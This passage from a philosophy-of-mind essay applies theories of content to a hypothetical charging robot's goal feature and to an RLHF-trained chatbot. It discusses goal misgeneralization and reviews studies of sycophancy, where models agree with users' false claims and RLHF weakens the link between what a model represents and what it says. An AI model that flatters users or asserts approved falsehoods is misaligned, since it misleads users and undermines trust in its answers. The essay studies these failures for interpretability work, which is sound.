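Many deployed networks have frozen weights, so their errors don't change them. Buckner holds that a frog that can never learn to stop snapping at pellets lacks forward-looking content, though it may have a simpler kind. By this standard, a frozen robot has no forward-looking content for the engineers to discover. They can unfreeze a copy, but then the capacity to learn belongs to the copy together with a training program that the deployed robot doesn't have.

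A weaker requirement would suit frozen networks better. According to Buckner, the philosophers Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski require only that a system can detect its errors, not that it becomes less likely to repeat them. The robot could meet this requirement by detecting that the docking plate is missing and driving on, even if it made the same mistake the next day.

The result also depends on who supplies the feedback. If two owners have copies of the same network, and one penalizes trips to lone lamps while the other rewards them, one copy will probably learn to avoid those lamps and the other to seek them. Buckner avoids this problem by excluding outside teachers, but this also excludes the reward program that taught the robot to find stations. Forecasting depends on human choices too, because someone decided that the network should forecast its battery reading. Training a copy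 to forecast only the corridor's brightness would do much less to make it distinguish lamps with stations from lamps without them.

The environment matters for the same reason. In a building where every lamp stands above a station, forecasts about charging won't distinguish lamps from stations, so they won't push F towards either one. When the engineers add lamps without stations, they change the environment that F's content is supposed to depend on.

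Finally, extra training can change what F represents instead of revealing it, just as training CoinRun agents with displaced coins produced different agents. To check for this, the engineers can train a second copy in a reversed world, where a pad under each lone lamp charges the robot and lone stations have no power. If F comes to indicate lamps there as quickly as it came to indicate stations in the ordinary world, the training is probably imposing the result. If F needs 200 trips to settle on stations in the ordinary world but 20,000 to settle on lamps in the reversed one, the original network was already closer to representing stations. Buckner could reply that F represents different things in the two environments. That is consistent with the theory, but the engineers could then not rely on F to represent the same thing when they moved the robot to another building.

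In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a similar difficulty with a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training and begins to disagree with its original labels. The detector may now detect cancer better than the people who labelled the cases, it may have found a medically sounder category than cancer, or it may have drifted to something useless. It is hard to say whether its outputs are still about cancer. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions will remain open until people decide how to interpret these systems.

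### Content from people's purposes

Cappelen and Dever are *externalists*: they think content depends partly on a system's surroundings and the people around it. They compare looking for content in a network's calculations to looking for a coin's value in its atoms. They draw on Saul Kripke's account of names, in which a name refers to whatever is at the start of a chain of uses, even if the speaker has false beliefs about it. For a credit-scoring network, they put training at the start of the chain. They think its output means "high risk" because training scored the network against cases that people had labelled "high risk".

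They develop this proposal for outputs and leave internal states such as F for later work. The robot's reward program might serve as the labels, but the disjunction problem can arise for labels too. In one of their cases, a programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk". The network might then have learned either "high risk" or "high risk or one of these three people". If the content is whatever the labelled cases share, the robot's training can't distinguish the station from the lamp, but if it is what the labeller intended, the content is "station".

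Cappelen and Dever choose between such rules by asking which would give the most knowledge to the people interpreting the system. This can make content depend on practical matters. Suppose the network misjudges bitcoin speculators, so that its output might mean either "high risk" or "bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator". The first interpretation gains some advantage if the bank already refuses to lend to speculators, and the second gains some if the bank has no such policy. A change in lending policy could therefore help change what the output means, without any change to the network.

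In their later paper *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever suggest that AI systems may have contents that no human language can express, and that the facts that determine those contents may differ from the facts that determine ours. If so, the correct content of F may be missing from the engineers' list because they have no words for it. But Cappelen and Dever don't think that just any fact could determine content. For a system that guides an economy, they think the right contents are those that make sense of judging it by how well it guides the economy.

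*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* bases the functions of a network's parts on people's purposes for the whole system. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. A part's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

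The philosopher C. Hurshman (2024) doubts that designers' intentions can give functions to the parts of an opaque network. According to *Doing without etiological functions*, Hurshman argues that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work. Nobody designed F, and the engineers didn't know it existed until they looked inside the trained network.

The reply uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually long in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates help it do so. On this view, the minerals' function is to form plates. Similarly, F can have a function because of what it contributes to the robot's job. If that function is to carry information about something, F misrepresents when it fails to do so.

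The robot's job is to reach stations, and F contributes mostly by responding to the lamps above them. The example leaves open whether F's function is to indicate stations, as it would be under Millikan's theory, or lamps, as it would be under Neander's. The comparison with concrete favours lamps, because the minerals' function is what they actually do rather than the result the builders wanted.

### Can the users' purpose predict what the robot will pursue?

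Suppose a second company buys an identical robot to inspect green lamps. If the users' purpose directly determined F's content, F would represent stations in the first robot and lamps in the second, much as Millikan's theory implied for the twin robots. But anyone who predicted from the first company's purpose that its robot would ignore lone lamps would usually be wrong.

This is a serious problem for attributing goals. If what people want determines what a goal feature represents, goal misgeneralization is impossible by definition, and every trip the robot makes to a lone lamp counts as a recognition error. The engineers would then give the robot a sharper camera when it needs a different goal.

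A defender of deployment functions can best answer by separating the purpose of the whole system from the contributions of its parts. The Romans' purpose determined what counted as success for their concrete, but not what the minerals did. In the same way, F can have the function of indicating lamps in a robot whose purpose is to reach stations. The engineers can then predict that the robot will stop at a lone lamp, and they can classify the stop as a failure. *Doing without etiological functions* argues that interpretability researchers usually want this kind of result, because they are trying to predict and fix failures in the tasks people now use a system for.

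This answer works, but the prediction comes entirely from finding out what F responds to, which the engineers have to do by experiment. In an example from Cappelen and Dever's book, a network trained to detect stop signs may instead respond to some complicated property of photographs that happened to accompany stop signs in training, so a few pieces of coloured tape on a sign can make it fail. Both companies should make the same prediction about where their robots will go. Their different purposes determine only that a stop at a lone lamp is a failure for the first company and a success for the second.

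## Deciding whether the disjunction is the right answer

Philosophers usually count it against a theory of content if it gives a state a disjunctive content such as "dog or fox". But some states may really have such contents, and the engineers shouldn't rule out "station or lamp" just because it is unwelcome. F may simply mistake lamps for stations. If it doesn't, there are at least four other reasons why it might fire for both:

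- *A disjunction.* F represents "station or lamp". Either object makes F correct, and it doesn't matter which one is there.
- *A broader property.* F represents something that stations and lamps share, such as being green at the top of an upright, much as "jade" covers two minerals.
- *Two goals and a switch.* The robot pursues stations in some settings and lamps in others, as the maze-solving mouse seemed to do with the cheese and the corner, and F serves both goals.
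- *Indeterminacy.* No fact settles whether F represents stations or lamps.

### Expectations, errors and trade-offs

The best evidence for a real disjunction is that other features in the network distinguish stations from lamps, while F has the same effects whichever is present. The network would then be like a guest who can taste the difference between tea and coffee and is happy with either, rather than a buyer who can't tell apart the two minerals called jade.

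New objects help separate the disjunction from the broader property. The engineers can put a green ball on a broomstick, which is neither a station nor a lamp. They can also cover the green status light on a station, which is still a station without it.

They can also make the robot choose by putting a lone station down one corridor and a lone lamp down another, varying the distances, and recording how much farther the robot will travel for one than for the other. If either object will do, it should usually go to the nearer one. If it has two goals and a switch between them, its preference should change with the setting. It might cross the building for a station when its battery is low and for a lamp when its battery is full.

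| Reading of F | Green ball on a broomstick | Station with its green light covered | Lone station or lone lamp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Station or lamp" | F stays low | F fires | The nearer one, in any setting |
| Green at the top of an upright | F fires | F stays low | The nearer one, in any setting |
| Two goals and a switch | F stays low | F fires | Depends on the setting |
| Station, with lamps mistaken for stations | F may fire by mistake | F fires | The station, given a clear view of both |

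No single trial is decisive, because F can miss an object or raise a false alarm on any of these readings. F also misses lone stations more often than lone lamps, so in the choice test the robot may choose the lamp because it has overlooked the station, just as some of the maze agents may have chosen the gem because they couldn't see the line. The engineers should count only the trials in which F fired for both objects on the way to the junction. Even then, a mild preference for lamps wouldn't rule out the disjunction, since a robot with a disjunctive goal may still slightly prefer one object, as the guest may slightly prefer coffee.

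The network's predictions help show what F represents only after the robot has encountered stations without lamps and lamps without stations. If F represents the disjunction, then when a half-hidden object makes F fire, the network should predict a docking plate and bare floor equally strongly.

### When no fact decides

The table omits indeterminacy because it implies nothing about when F fires. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, defines it as a situation in which a state meets a theory's conditions for more than one content. The theory can still rule out other contents. For example, Bergman imagines a theory on which a thought represents whatever helped to cause it, so the thought "my mother is tall" might be about her height or about the Christmas visit that prompted it, but not about the first moon landing.

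Indeterminacy also differs from a disjunction. If F represents "station or lamp", it is correct at a lone lamp. If F is indeterminate between "station" and "lamp", it is wrong there on the first reading and correct on the second, and no further fact settles which reading is right.

In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez shows how such a tie can arise. An imaginary creature has a mechanism that switches on near orange, round things, most of which are peaches, and makes the creature eat them. Natural selection kept the mechanism because it was useful. It was equally useful whether we describe it as detecting peaches or as detecting orange, round things, because the creature ate the same things under either description.

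The same calculation works for the robot. Suppose F sends it on 100 trips, 80 to stations with lamps and 20 to lone lamps, and that each charge earns 10 points and each wasted trip loses 1.

- As a station feature, F has 80 successes worth 800 points and 20 false alarms that cost 20, which makes 780.
- As a lamp feature, F has 100 successes worth 7.8 points each on average, which also makes 780.

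F's total usefulness therefore can't favour either content. A theory needs some further principle, and Millikan and Neander chose different ones.

In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) argues that some states really are indeterminate. Philosophers can't agree on what a correct theory should imply about the frog, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the frog's state has no single content. Disagreement on its own is weak evidence for this, since people disagree about many questions that have answers. It is stronger evidence in the robot's case, because Millikan and Neander would still disagree even if the engineers had a complete record of training.

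The engineers should still be slow to conclude that F is indeterminate between lamps and green patches. If they haven't yet shown the robot a photograph of a lamp, it is too early to conclude this because they are missing a measurement.

### Agar's argument for a broader property

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog appears and make them freeze. Fodor's objection about flies and black specks also applies here, since a rabbit that freezes at anything resembling a dog also survives. Millikan and Neander reply that only real dogs prey on rabbits, so avoiding dogs explains the rabbits' success.

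Nicholas Agar (1993) extended this reply. If content depends on what explains success, then "dog" isn't quite right either, because freezing helped because the animal was a predator with a certain appearance, whatever its species. On Agar's view, the neurons represent something like "predator of such and such characteristics". Firing at a wolf is then not an error, and we don't need the content "dog or wolf" to explain why, but firing at a stuffed dog still is an error.

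Agar's argument is a good reason to replace a disjunction with a broader property when both disjuncts contributed to success. If half the training stations had stood on the floor and half had hung on the wall, "charger with a green light" would be a better content for F than "floor station or wall station". But lone lamps never charged the robot, so the argument leads back to the conjunction rather than to a property that stations and lone lamps share. If F's content is the conjunction, F is wrong at a lone lamp.

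Artiga objects that this approach puts too much into a state's content. By the same reasoning, a dragonfly's neurons would represent a black, small, non-poisonous, nutritious, fitness-enhancing mosquito, which no scientist would say. Martínez looks instead for the kind of thing that explains why the properties occur together. Peaches are orange, round and nutritious because they are peaches, so the creature's state represents peaches. Stations and lamps occurred together because the engineers habitually installed them as a unit, so the nearest equivalent for F would be "charging bay". It isn't clear that an installation habit is the sort of thing Martínez has in mind.

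### The case against a disjunctive content

The main objection to the disjunction, as to the crude causal theory, is that anyone can turn an error into a success by adding its cause as another disjunct. The disjunction can even include things that have never made F fire. For example, "station, lamp or flying pig" fits every frame the engineers have recorded, because none of the frames shows a flying pig.

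Disjunctions also tend to explain success poorly. In training, the robot recharged because it reached stations. It also reached "a station or a lamp", but a robot that reached only lone lamps would have run out of power. This argument is stronger against the claim that F detects the disjunction than against the claim that the robot pursues it. A trained system can pursue something that did not help it earn reward, since otherwise goal misgeneralization could not happen.

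### The case for a disjunctive content

Suppose the network can tell stations from lamps, but F leads to the same steering and the same later learning at both. Calling F wrong at lamps would then not help the engineers predict what the robot will do, because it would only mean that they had hoped for something else.

Bergman reports a related doubt that Neander has about the frog. A frog that snaps at a pellet is working exactly as evolution designed it to, so it seems strange to say that its visual system has made an error. People do make errors without malfunctioning, but Neander attributes these to inference, because a sound method of inference can still lead to a false conclusion. For the robot, this suggests examining the steps between the lamp and F. If green light simply triggers F, it is hard to see where a mistake could have occurred, but if the network first registers the lamp and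 then infers a station from it, that conclusion can be false.

Some errors don't depend on anyone's interests. If F's response to the lamp drops when bare floor comes into view, the network is correcting its own false alarm. In the earlier example, though, F kept most of its response even when the floor was clearly visible.

Accepting "station or lamp" is reasonable if the engineers fixed the list before testing, the network can tell the two objects apart, and F still has the same effects at both. The results so far don't meet this standard, because the engineers haven't shown that the network distinguishes stations from lamps and haven't given the robot a choice between them.

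### Could everything that triggers a state fail to satisfy it?

Every candidate so far at least sometimes makes F fire. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that a state's content might be something that none of its triggers satisfies. If nothing were really coloured, for example, our experiences of colour would be wrong about ripe tomatoes in the same way every time. Mendelovici calls this *reliable misrepresentation* and compares it to an admissions test that gives a student much the same score on each attempt but doesn't measure aptitude. The test does measure something, perhaps hours of preparation.

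A state of this kind can still be useful. If you always misperceive your car as red, you can find it in a car park by looking for a red car.

If a state's content is fixed by what causes it in certain privileged conditions, such as those in which it helped an animal's ancestors, the state can't be wrong in those conditions. Mendelovici objects that a reliably false state could still be useful there, and that a theory of content shouldn't rule this out in advance. Reliable error is a different problem from the disjunction problem, which concerns occasional mistakes.

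Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that teleosemantics allows for much systematic error. When hairs on a cockroach's abdomen detect moving air, the cockroach flees. Usually there is no predator, so the state that represents one is probably false most of the time, but it was right often enough for selection to favour it. A toad raised in a laboratory, where it sees only pellets, may be wrong about prey all its life. Similarly, if someone moves the robot to a building with lone lamps and no stations, F will be wrong on Millikan's theory every time a lamp makes it fire.

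In Mendelovici (2016), *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, the answer is that such cases don't last. If snapping at pellets keeps feeding toads, selection will eventually make pellets part of what the state represents. Further training that rewarded trips to lamps in the robot's new building would likewise make lamps part of what F represents. Teleosemantics still rules out a stable case in which selection kept a state because of one property but the state represents another.

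Artiga accepts this but doesn't consider it an objection, because it only restates the theory. Mendelovici replies that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows directly from a theory, and gives an example of something the theory would prevent us from explaining. People use feelings of heaviness to sort and recognize objects, but they may also infer that whatever is hard to lift on Earth will be hard to lift on the Moon. Perhaps they infer this because the feelings represent heaviness as belonging to the object alone, when it also depends on the planet.

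A robot could show a similar pattern. Suppose that whenever F fires, the network forecasts a charge, even from a station that someone has unplugged and left in a storeroom. F might represent "thing that charges robots wherever it is", which no station is, or it might represent stations, about which the network has learned something false. The mistaken forecast is consistent with both, so Mendelovici's kind of evidence gives the engineers at most a reason to consider a content that nothing in the building satisfies. If F had such a content and served as a goal, it wouldn't be mistaken, but the robot would be pursuing something it could never reach.

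### The verdicts on the robot

The table lists what each theory implies about F, given the results assumed so far. "Open" means the engineers have not yet run the experiment the theory requires.

| Theory | Evidence it uses | Content of F | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Everything that makes F fire | Station or lamp, plus any other trigger | The discovery of another trigger |
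| Dretske's requirement of certainty | How probable each candidate is when F fires in training | None | A firing threshold with no false alarms, which would favour "station under a lamp" |
| Mutual information | How closely F's firing matches each candidate | Station or lamp | A test set with few empty frames, which would favour the lamp |
| Rupert's success rate | How often each object makes F fire | Lamp, if the theory applies to lamps at all | A test set with few lone stations, which would add the station |
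| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Whether silencing one object's route also stops the other | Open | "Lamp" if stations depend on the lamp route, "station" if lamps depend on the station route |
| Millikan, and probably Shea | What explains the robot's success in training | Station | A reward program that also paid for lone lamps |
| Neander | What F responded to as training strengthened it | Lamp | Saved copies in which F depended on the station route |
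| Agar | Every property that helped cause F's selection | Station under a green lamp | Evidence that the lamp played no part |
| Buckner | Where the robot's own forecasting errors would push F | Open | Repeated runs of further training that settle on one object |
| Deployment functions | What F contributes to the job people use the robot for | Probably lamp | Evidence that F helps by responding to the station itself |

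The engineers shouldn't decide by counting how many theories give each answer, because the crude causal theory, mutual information and Rupert's rule all draw on the same few firing rates, so their results aren't independent. The disjunction appears only in the rows for the crude causal theory and mutual information, which depend on what goes with F's firing and not on why F is there or what it does.

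### How to report a disagreement

An engineer who reads that "F represents stations" may reasonably order a sharper camera, expecting the robot to stop confusing lamps with stations. Whether this makes sense depends on the theory behind the statement. If the theory is Buckner's, the robot's own forecasting errors would tend to make F ignore lone lamps, so better evidence about the floor has a fair chance of helping. On Millikan's theory, F represents stations because only stations earned reward, which is no reason to expect a better camera to change anything.

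The engineers should therefore name the theory behind each attribution and state which predictions differ. For example, they might write that F represents stations on Millikan's theory and lamps on Neander's. They should add that both attributions are compatible with the robot's stopping at the next lone lamp, but that they differ over whether the stop is an error, which no experiment on the finished network can settle. If they compare Buckner's theory with Neander's, they would also include a prediction to test. If F represents stations on Buckner's theory, further training on the robot's own forecasts should usually make F stop firing for lone lamps, whereas the attribution of lamps on Neander's theory implies nothing about the effects of further training.

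## A language model trained on human ratings: truth or approval

The robot's reward program checked for a station, but companies that train chatbots seldom have a program that checks for truth, so they rely on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The company then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters mostly prefer true answers, but they sometimes approve false answers that they believe or reject true answers that they doubt.

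Suppose engineers find a feature, G, that makes a chatbot favour answers that are both true and approved. They want true answers, so truth is the target and approval is the proxy. But here the reward depends on approval, so an approved falsehood earns the chatbot as much as an approved truth. The robot, by contrast, earned nothing for a lone lamp.

### True, approved or typical of the text

During *pre-training*, before the ratings began, the model learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. True statements are common in that text, so G may represent "typical of the text". The table shows how each candidate applies to four kinds of answer.

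| Candidate content of G | Surprising truth that raters doubt | Popular mistake that raters share | Common myth that raters reject | Correct product of two long random numbers, checked by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Approved by raters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| True or approved | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| True and approved | No | No | No | Yes |
| Typical of the text | No | Yes | Yes | No |

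Truth and approval are partly stages of one process, unlike the station and the lamp, which were separate objects. An answer's truth affects whether raters approve it, their approval shapes the reward model, and the reward model sets the reward. Truth affects the reward only in this way, so it is related to approval much as reaching the station was related to touching the charging contacts. Approval also has other causes, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user's opinion, which is why the two are only partly stages of one process.

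G must respond to signs of truth or approval in the text, using whatever the network learned in training, because nobody has given the rating yet and a chatbot that receives only text can't check an answer against the world. This suggests a nearer candidate for what G represents, "what the network itself accepts". *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) took probes trained on true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probes seemed to track the models' own judgements, which can be false, and helped predict when a model would retract an answer. But if G represented whatever the network accepts, it would be correct even when the network accepted a falsehood. This candidate is excluded by the earlier rule that engineers list only things they can vary without consulting the network.

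### Can a feature trained on text be about the world?

Some philosophers would also remove "true" from the list. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, and they deny that anything inside a text-trained model is about the world.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) argues that some of a language model's internal states are about the world. It draws two conditions from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a process of selection must have favoured it for carrying that information. The training text carries information about the world indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote it. For the selection condition, the paper relies mainly on the training that follows pre-training. It imagines judges who rank answers solely by truth. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable, which favours internal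 states that carry information about the facts. Those states can be about the world even if the model still makes mistakes.

This argument supports "true" over "typical of the text" more strongly than it supports "true" over "approved". If raters rank answers by truth alone and never make mistakes, truth and approval coincide. With ordinary raters, training also favours states that help the model produce popular mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their conclusion to subjects in which the ratings emphasized accuracy, and the engineers would have to find out which subjects those were.

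Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pre-training alone can be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal record of the board. When researchers changed a piece in that record from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that ordinary text has nothing like the strict rules of a game. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) likewise think that language models represent the world, but they note that pre-training pushes models toward plausible continuations rather than true ones.

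*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) also starts from teleosemantics but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that features in a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects them to human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings. G's content would then be something like "what people believe", which differs slightly from "approved" because a rater may approve a flattering answer without believing it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is more sceptical, and holds that any beliefs a language model has are about statistical relations between words. That favours "typical of the text", though this description fits less naturally if ratings have taught the model to avoid common myths. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, suggests that a language model as a whole represents a class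 of appropriate writing, which its makers define.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues directly against Coelho Mollo and Millière. A frog whose visual system misfires goes hungry, so the world selects among frogs, whereas a language model's training selects for acceptable language. Raters care about facts, but they compare the text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. On this view, the model's connection with the world comes from the raters. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a chatbot to Mars, where it keeps recommending that they step outside for fresh air. It makes this mistake because its states vary with what people have written, and people have not yet written much about living on Mars.

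The point about the number is weaker than it looks, because the robot's reward was also only a number. The cause of the number matters more, and it often included the truth of the answer. The Mars example doesn't favour Cojocariu either, since a defender of world-directed content can say that the chatbot has a false view of what is outside. In a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and testimony, though they don't depend on such sources for everything. Cojocariu's stronger point is that raters can reward only what they believe. When their belief is false, they reward the false answer, so ratings select for truth only as far as the raters know it.

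### Matching the facts, the text or the raters

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) considers an account of representation based on resemblance instead of information. On a map, the distances between dots match the distances between towns. Similarly, relations among a network's internal states may match relations among things in the world. Such matches are easy to find, so Williams also requires that the network use the internal relations in its processing and that its success depend on how good the match is.

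There is evidence that networks do use some relations. In one experiment that Williams describes, adding a particular vector inside a model changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector changed "China" to "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

Whether the match contributes to success depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard. A model that answers "Warsaw" still succeeds if its task is to predict text, but fails if its task is to give true answers. Williams argues that a model's training history determines which task it has. Pre-training rewards probable text, whereas human feedback can penalize an answer for being false.

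In the same example, the true answer and the approved answer can also differ. If RLHF continued during those weeks, raters who hadn't heard the news would reward "Warsaw". Whether that answer counts as a success depends on whether the model's task is to give true answers or answers that raters accept, and Williams's account of RLHF doesn't determine which.

Williams proposes changing a model's internal geometry to match either the facts or the statistics of text more closely, then checking which change improves performance more. The two can differ, since people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports a partial version of this test. Researchers shifted a model's internal locations for cities away from the true ones, and the model became worse at naming the cities' countries, but they didn't test a rival structure.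 For G, the engineers would need to compare the facts, the statistics of text and the raters' beliefs.

### Agreement with users who are right or wrong

A related proxy is agreement with the user. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models arithmetic problems and simple factual questions, each with a user's proposed answer, which was either right or wrong. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. They called repeating a user's right answer *genuine agreement* and repeating a wrong one *sycophantic agreement*.

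For each kind of agreement, they computed a direction by averaging the activations for examples of it and subtracting the average for all other examples. In layers 2 to 10 of their main model, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. In the middle layers, the directions distinguished the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly. Other models showed the same pattern.

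The network therefore distinguishes agreeing with a truth from agreeing with a falsehood, but it needn't have a separate mechanism for each. Suppose its activations contain one component, **a**, for whether the reply agrees with the user, and a perpendicular component, **t**, for whether the user's claim is true. With equal numbers of all four combinations, the method gives a direction along **a** + **t** for genuine agreement and along **a** − **t** for sycophantic agreement. The cosine between them is

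$$\frac{|\mathbf{a}|^2 - |\mathbf{t}|^2}{|\mathbf{a}|^2 + |\mathbf{t}|^2}$$

This is 0.99 if **t** is about 7% as long as **a**, and 0.07 if it is about 93% as long. A single agreement feature and a truth signal that grows stronger in later layers could therefore produce both figures.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the models. Adding the sycophantic direction made a model agree with more false claims and hardly changed its agreement with true ones. Subtracting the genuine direction made it agree with fewer true claims and hardly changed its agreement with false ones. These results are weaker evidence for two mechanisms than they seem, because without steering the main model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. A single agreement feature could produce the same pattern, since turning it up couldn't have increased agreement with true claims and turning it down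 could hardly have reduced agreement with false ones. The researchers report that the effects persisted when they removed the other behaviours' directions, and that the separation also held on harder tests. Those results are more informative if the starting rates left room for agreement to both rise and fall.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a direction that works like a single control. The researchers computed it by subtracting the model's average activations for disagreement from those for agreement. Steering against this direction reduced agreement with correct statements as well as sycophantic agreement. The model distinguished the two kinds of agreement internally, but the direction overlapped equally with both. We would expect this if the direction were **a**.

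This direction has the same effect whether the claim is true or false, even though the network can tell the difference. That resembles the evidence for a real disjunction, here "true or believed by the user". But when a model correctly contradicts a user, a feature for this disjunction should fire because the answer is true, while a feature for agreement should not. In the early layers that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, the directions mainly separated agreement from disagreement, which favours "agrees with the user" for those layers.

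None of this separates truth from *rater* approval. A rater who knows the subject may prefer an answer that corrects the user.

### Falsehoods that people once believed

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested a direction more directly tied to truth. They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, then had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. To separate belief from truth, they compared falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light, with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

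The probe's scale runs from 0 for the average falsehood to 1 for the average truth. Training on 300 answers in character made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the character's identity 98.4% of the time, but raised the probe's reading by only 0.05 for falsehoods the character believed. A deeper form of character training raised it by 0.124. If the probe's direction represented what the model is about to assert, the first kind of training should have raised the reading much more.

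The probe was somewhat sensitive to belief, however. Playing a character lowered its readings less for falsehoods the character believed than for those the character rejected. This was true of all 15 characters, with both prompting and ordinary training. After ordinary training, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average falsehood. The network may have been uncertain about them, or the direction may partly represent what people have believed or written. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such probes capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.

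To apply the separating-input test to G, engineers would replace the historical characters with the raters. They would collect falsehoods that the raters approved, similar falsehoods that the raters rejected, and truths that the raters rejected. They would then match the three groups for how often such statements appear in text. None of the studies above made this comparison.

A truth direction may also detect truth without influencing the model's answers. Sturgeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which pushing a model's activations along such a direction made its answers more truthful, which suggests that the direction can also steer the model. But further training can change the direction. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on harmful examples that caused broad misbehaviour, the truth direction rotated to a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original, and they had to train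 new probes. Engineers who follow G through RLHF would face the same difficulty.

### Does the pull of the user's opinion depend on the facts?

A user's opinion is some evidence about the right answer. A network might be sycophantic because it treats the opinion as evidence of the truth, much as the robot might treat a lamp as evidence of a station. Or the opinion might affect the answer in a way that has nothing to do with the facts.

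Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, carried out half of the dependence test. They studied *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text, and found that a user's stated opinion reaches the end of the prompt early in processing and then biases how the model retrieves the answer. Disabling the heads responsible greatly reduced sycophancy but left factual accuracy largely intact, so the route from facts to answers doesn't depend on the route from opinions to answers.

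To complete the test, the engineers would have to disable the heads that retrieve facts and check whether opinions still influence the answer. If opinions lose their influence, Fodor's theory supports truth over approval, and sycophantic agreement is a mistake about the facts. If opinions keep their influence, the two links are independent and the theory can't be used to decide between truth and approval. The engineers would also have to measure G itself, because Chen and colleagues measured only the model's answers.

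Researchers would need to look for more than one route from a user's opinion to the model's answer. Chen and colleagues found that when a user only asks "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppresses the model's original answer. A single direction may not capture giving in to pushback either. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that neither model it studied had a usable direction for this behaviour. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering worked better on a subset of heads than on other parts of the model.

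### What the ratings selected

The engineers can run the reward model on any answer, just as the robot's engineers could run the reward program on simulated trips. If the reward model scores popular mistakes above surprising truths, the ratings have rewarded approval over truth.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how to predict the effect on the model. Suppose that before RLHF, a share p of its answers endorse the user's stated belief. To a first approximation, whether training increases that share depends on the sign of the covariance between endorsement and reward:

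$$\mathrm{Cov} = p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{endorse}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\right)$$

The terms in brackets are the average rewards for answers that endorse the belief and for those that don't. If 30% of answers endorse it and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.5, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021, so endorsement increases. Shapira and colleagues trace such gaps to bias in the raters' preferences and propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

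The engineers can do the same calculation for truth. Both covariances may be positive because many answers are both true and agreeable, so the engineers should also compare agreeable answers with less agreeable ones that are equally true. If the agreeable answers still get higher ratings, the ratings reward agreement itself.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF that aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. The association between the model's claims and the information it had been given fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it still represented the facts accurately, so training seems to have weakened the link between its representations and its claims. This is evidence about what that training rewarded, but it doesn't identify a feature.

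For the robot, Millikan's theory favoured the target and Neander's favoured the proxy, but for G this may be reversed. The chatbot is rewarded for falsehoods that raters approve and not for truths they reject, so Millikan's theory may favour approval, at least on subjects where raters often make mistakes. Where raters check answers carefully, truth helps explain their approval, so the case for truth is stronger. Neander's theory could favour truth if RLHF took over a truth-detecting feature that pre-training had already produced. To check whether it did, the engineers could repeat the robot's saved-copy test on copies of the chatbot from before and during RLHF, silencing the routes for facts and for users' opinions. None of these studies reports that experiment.
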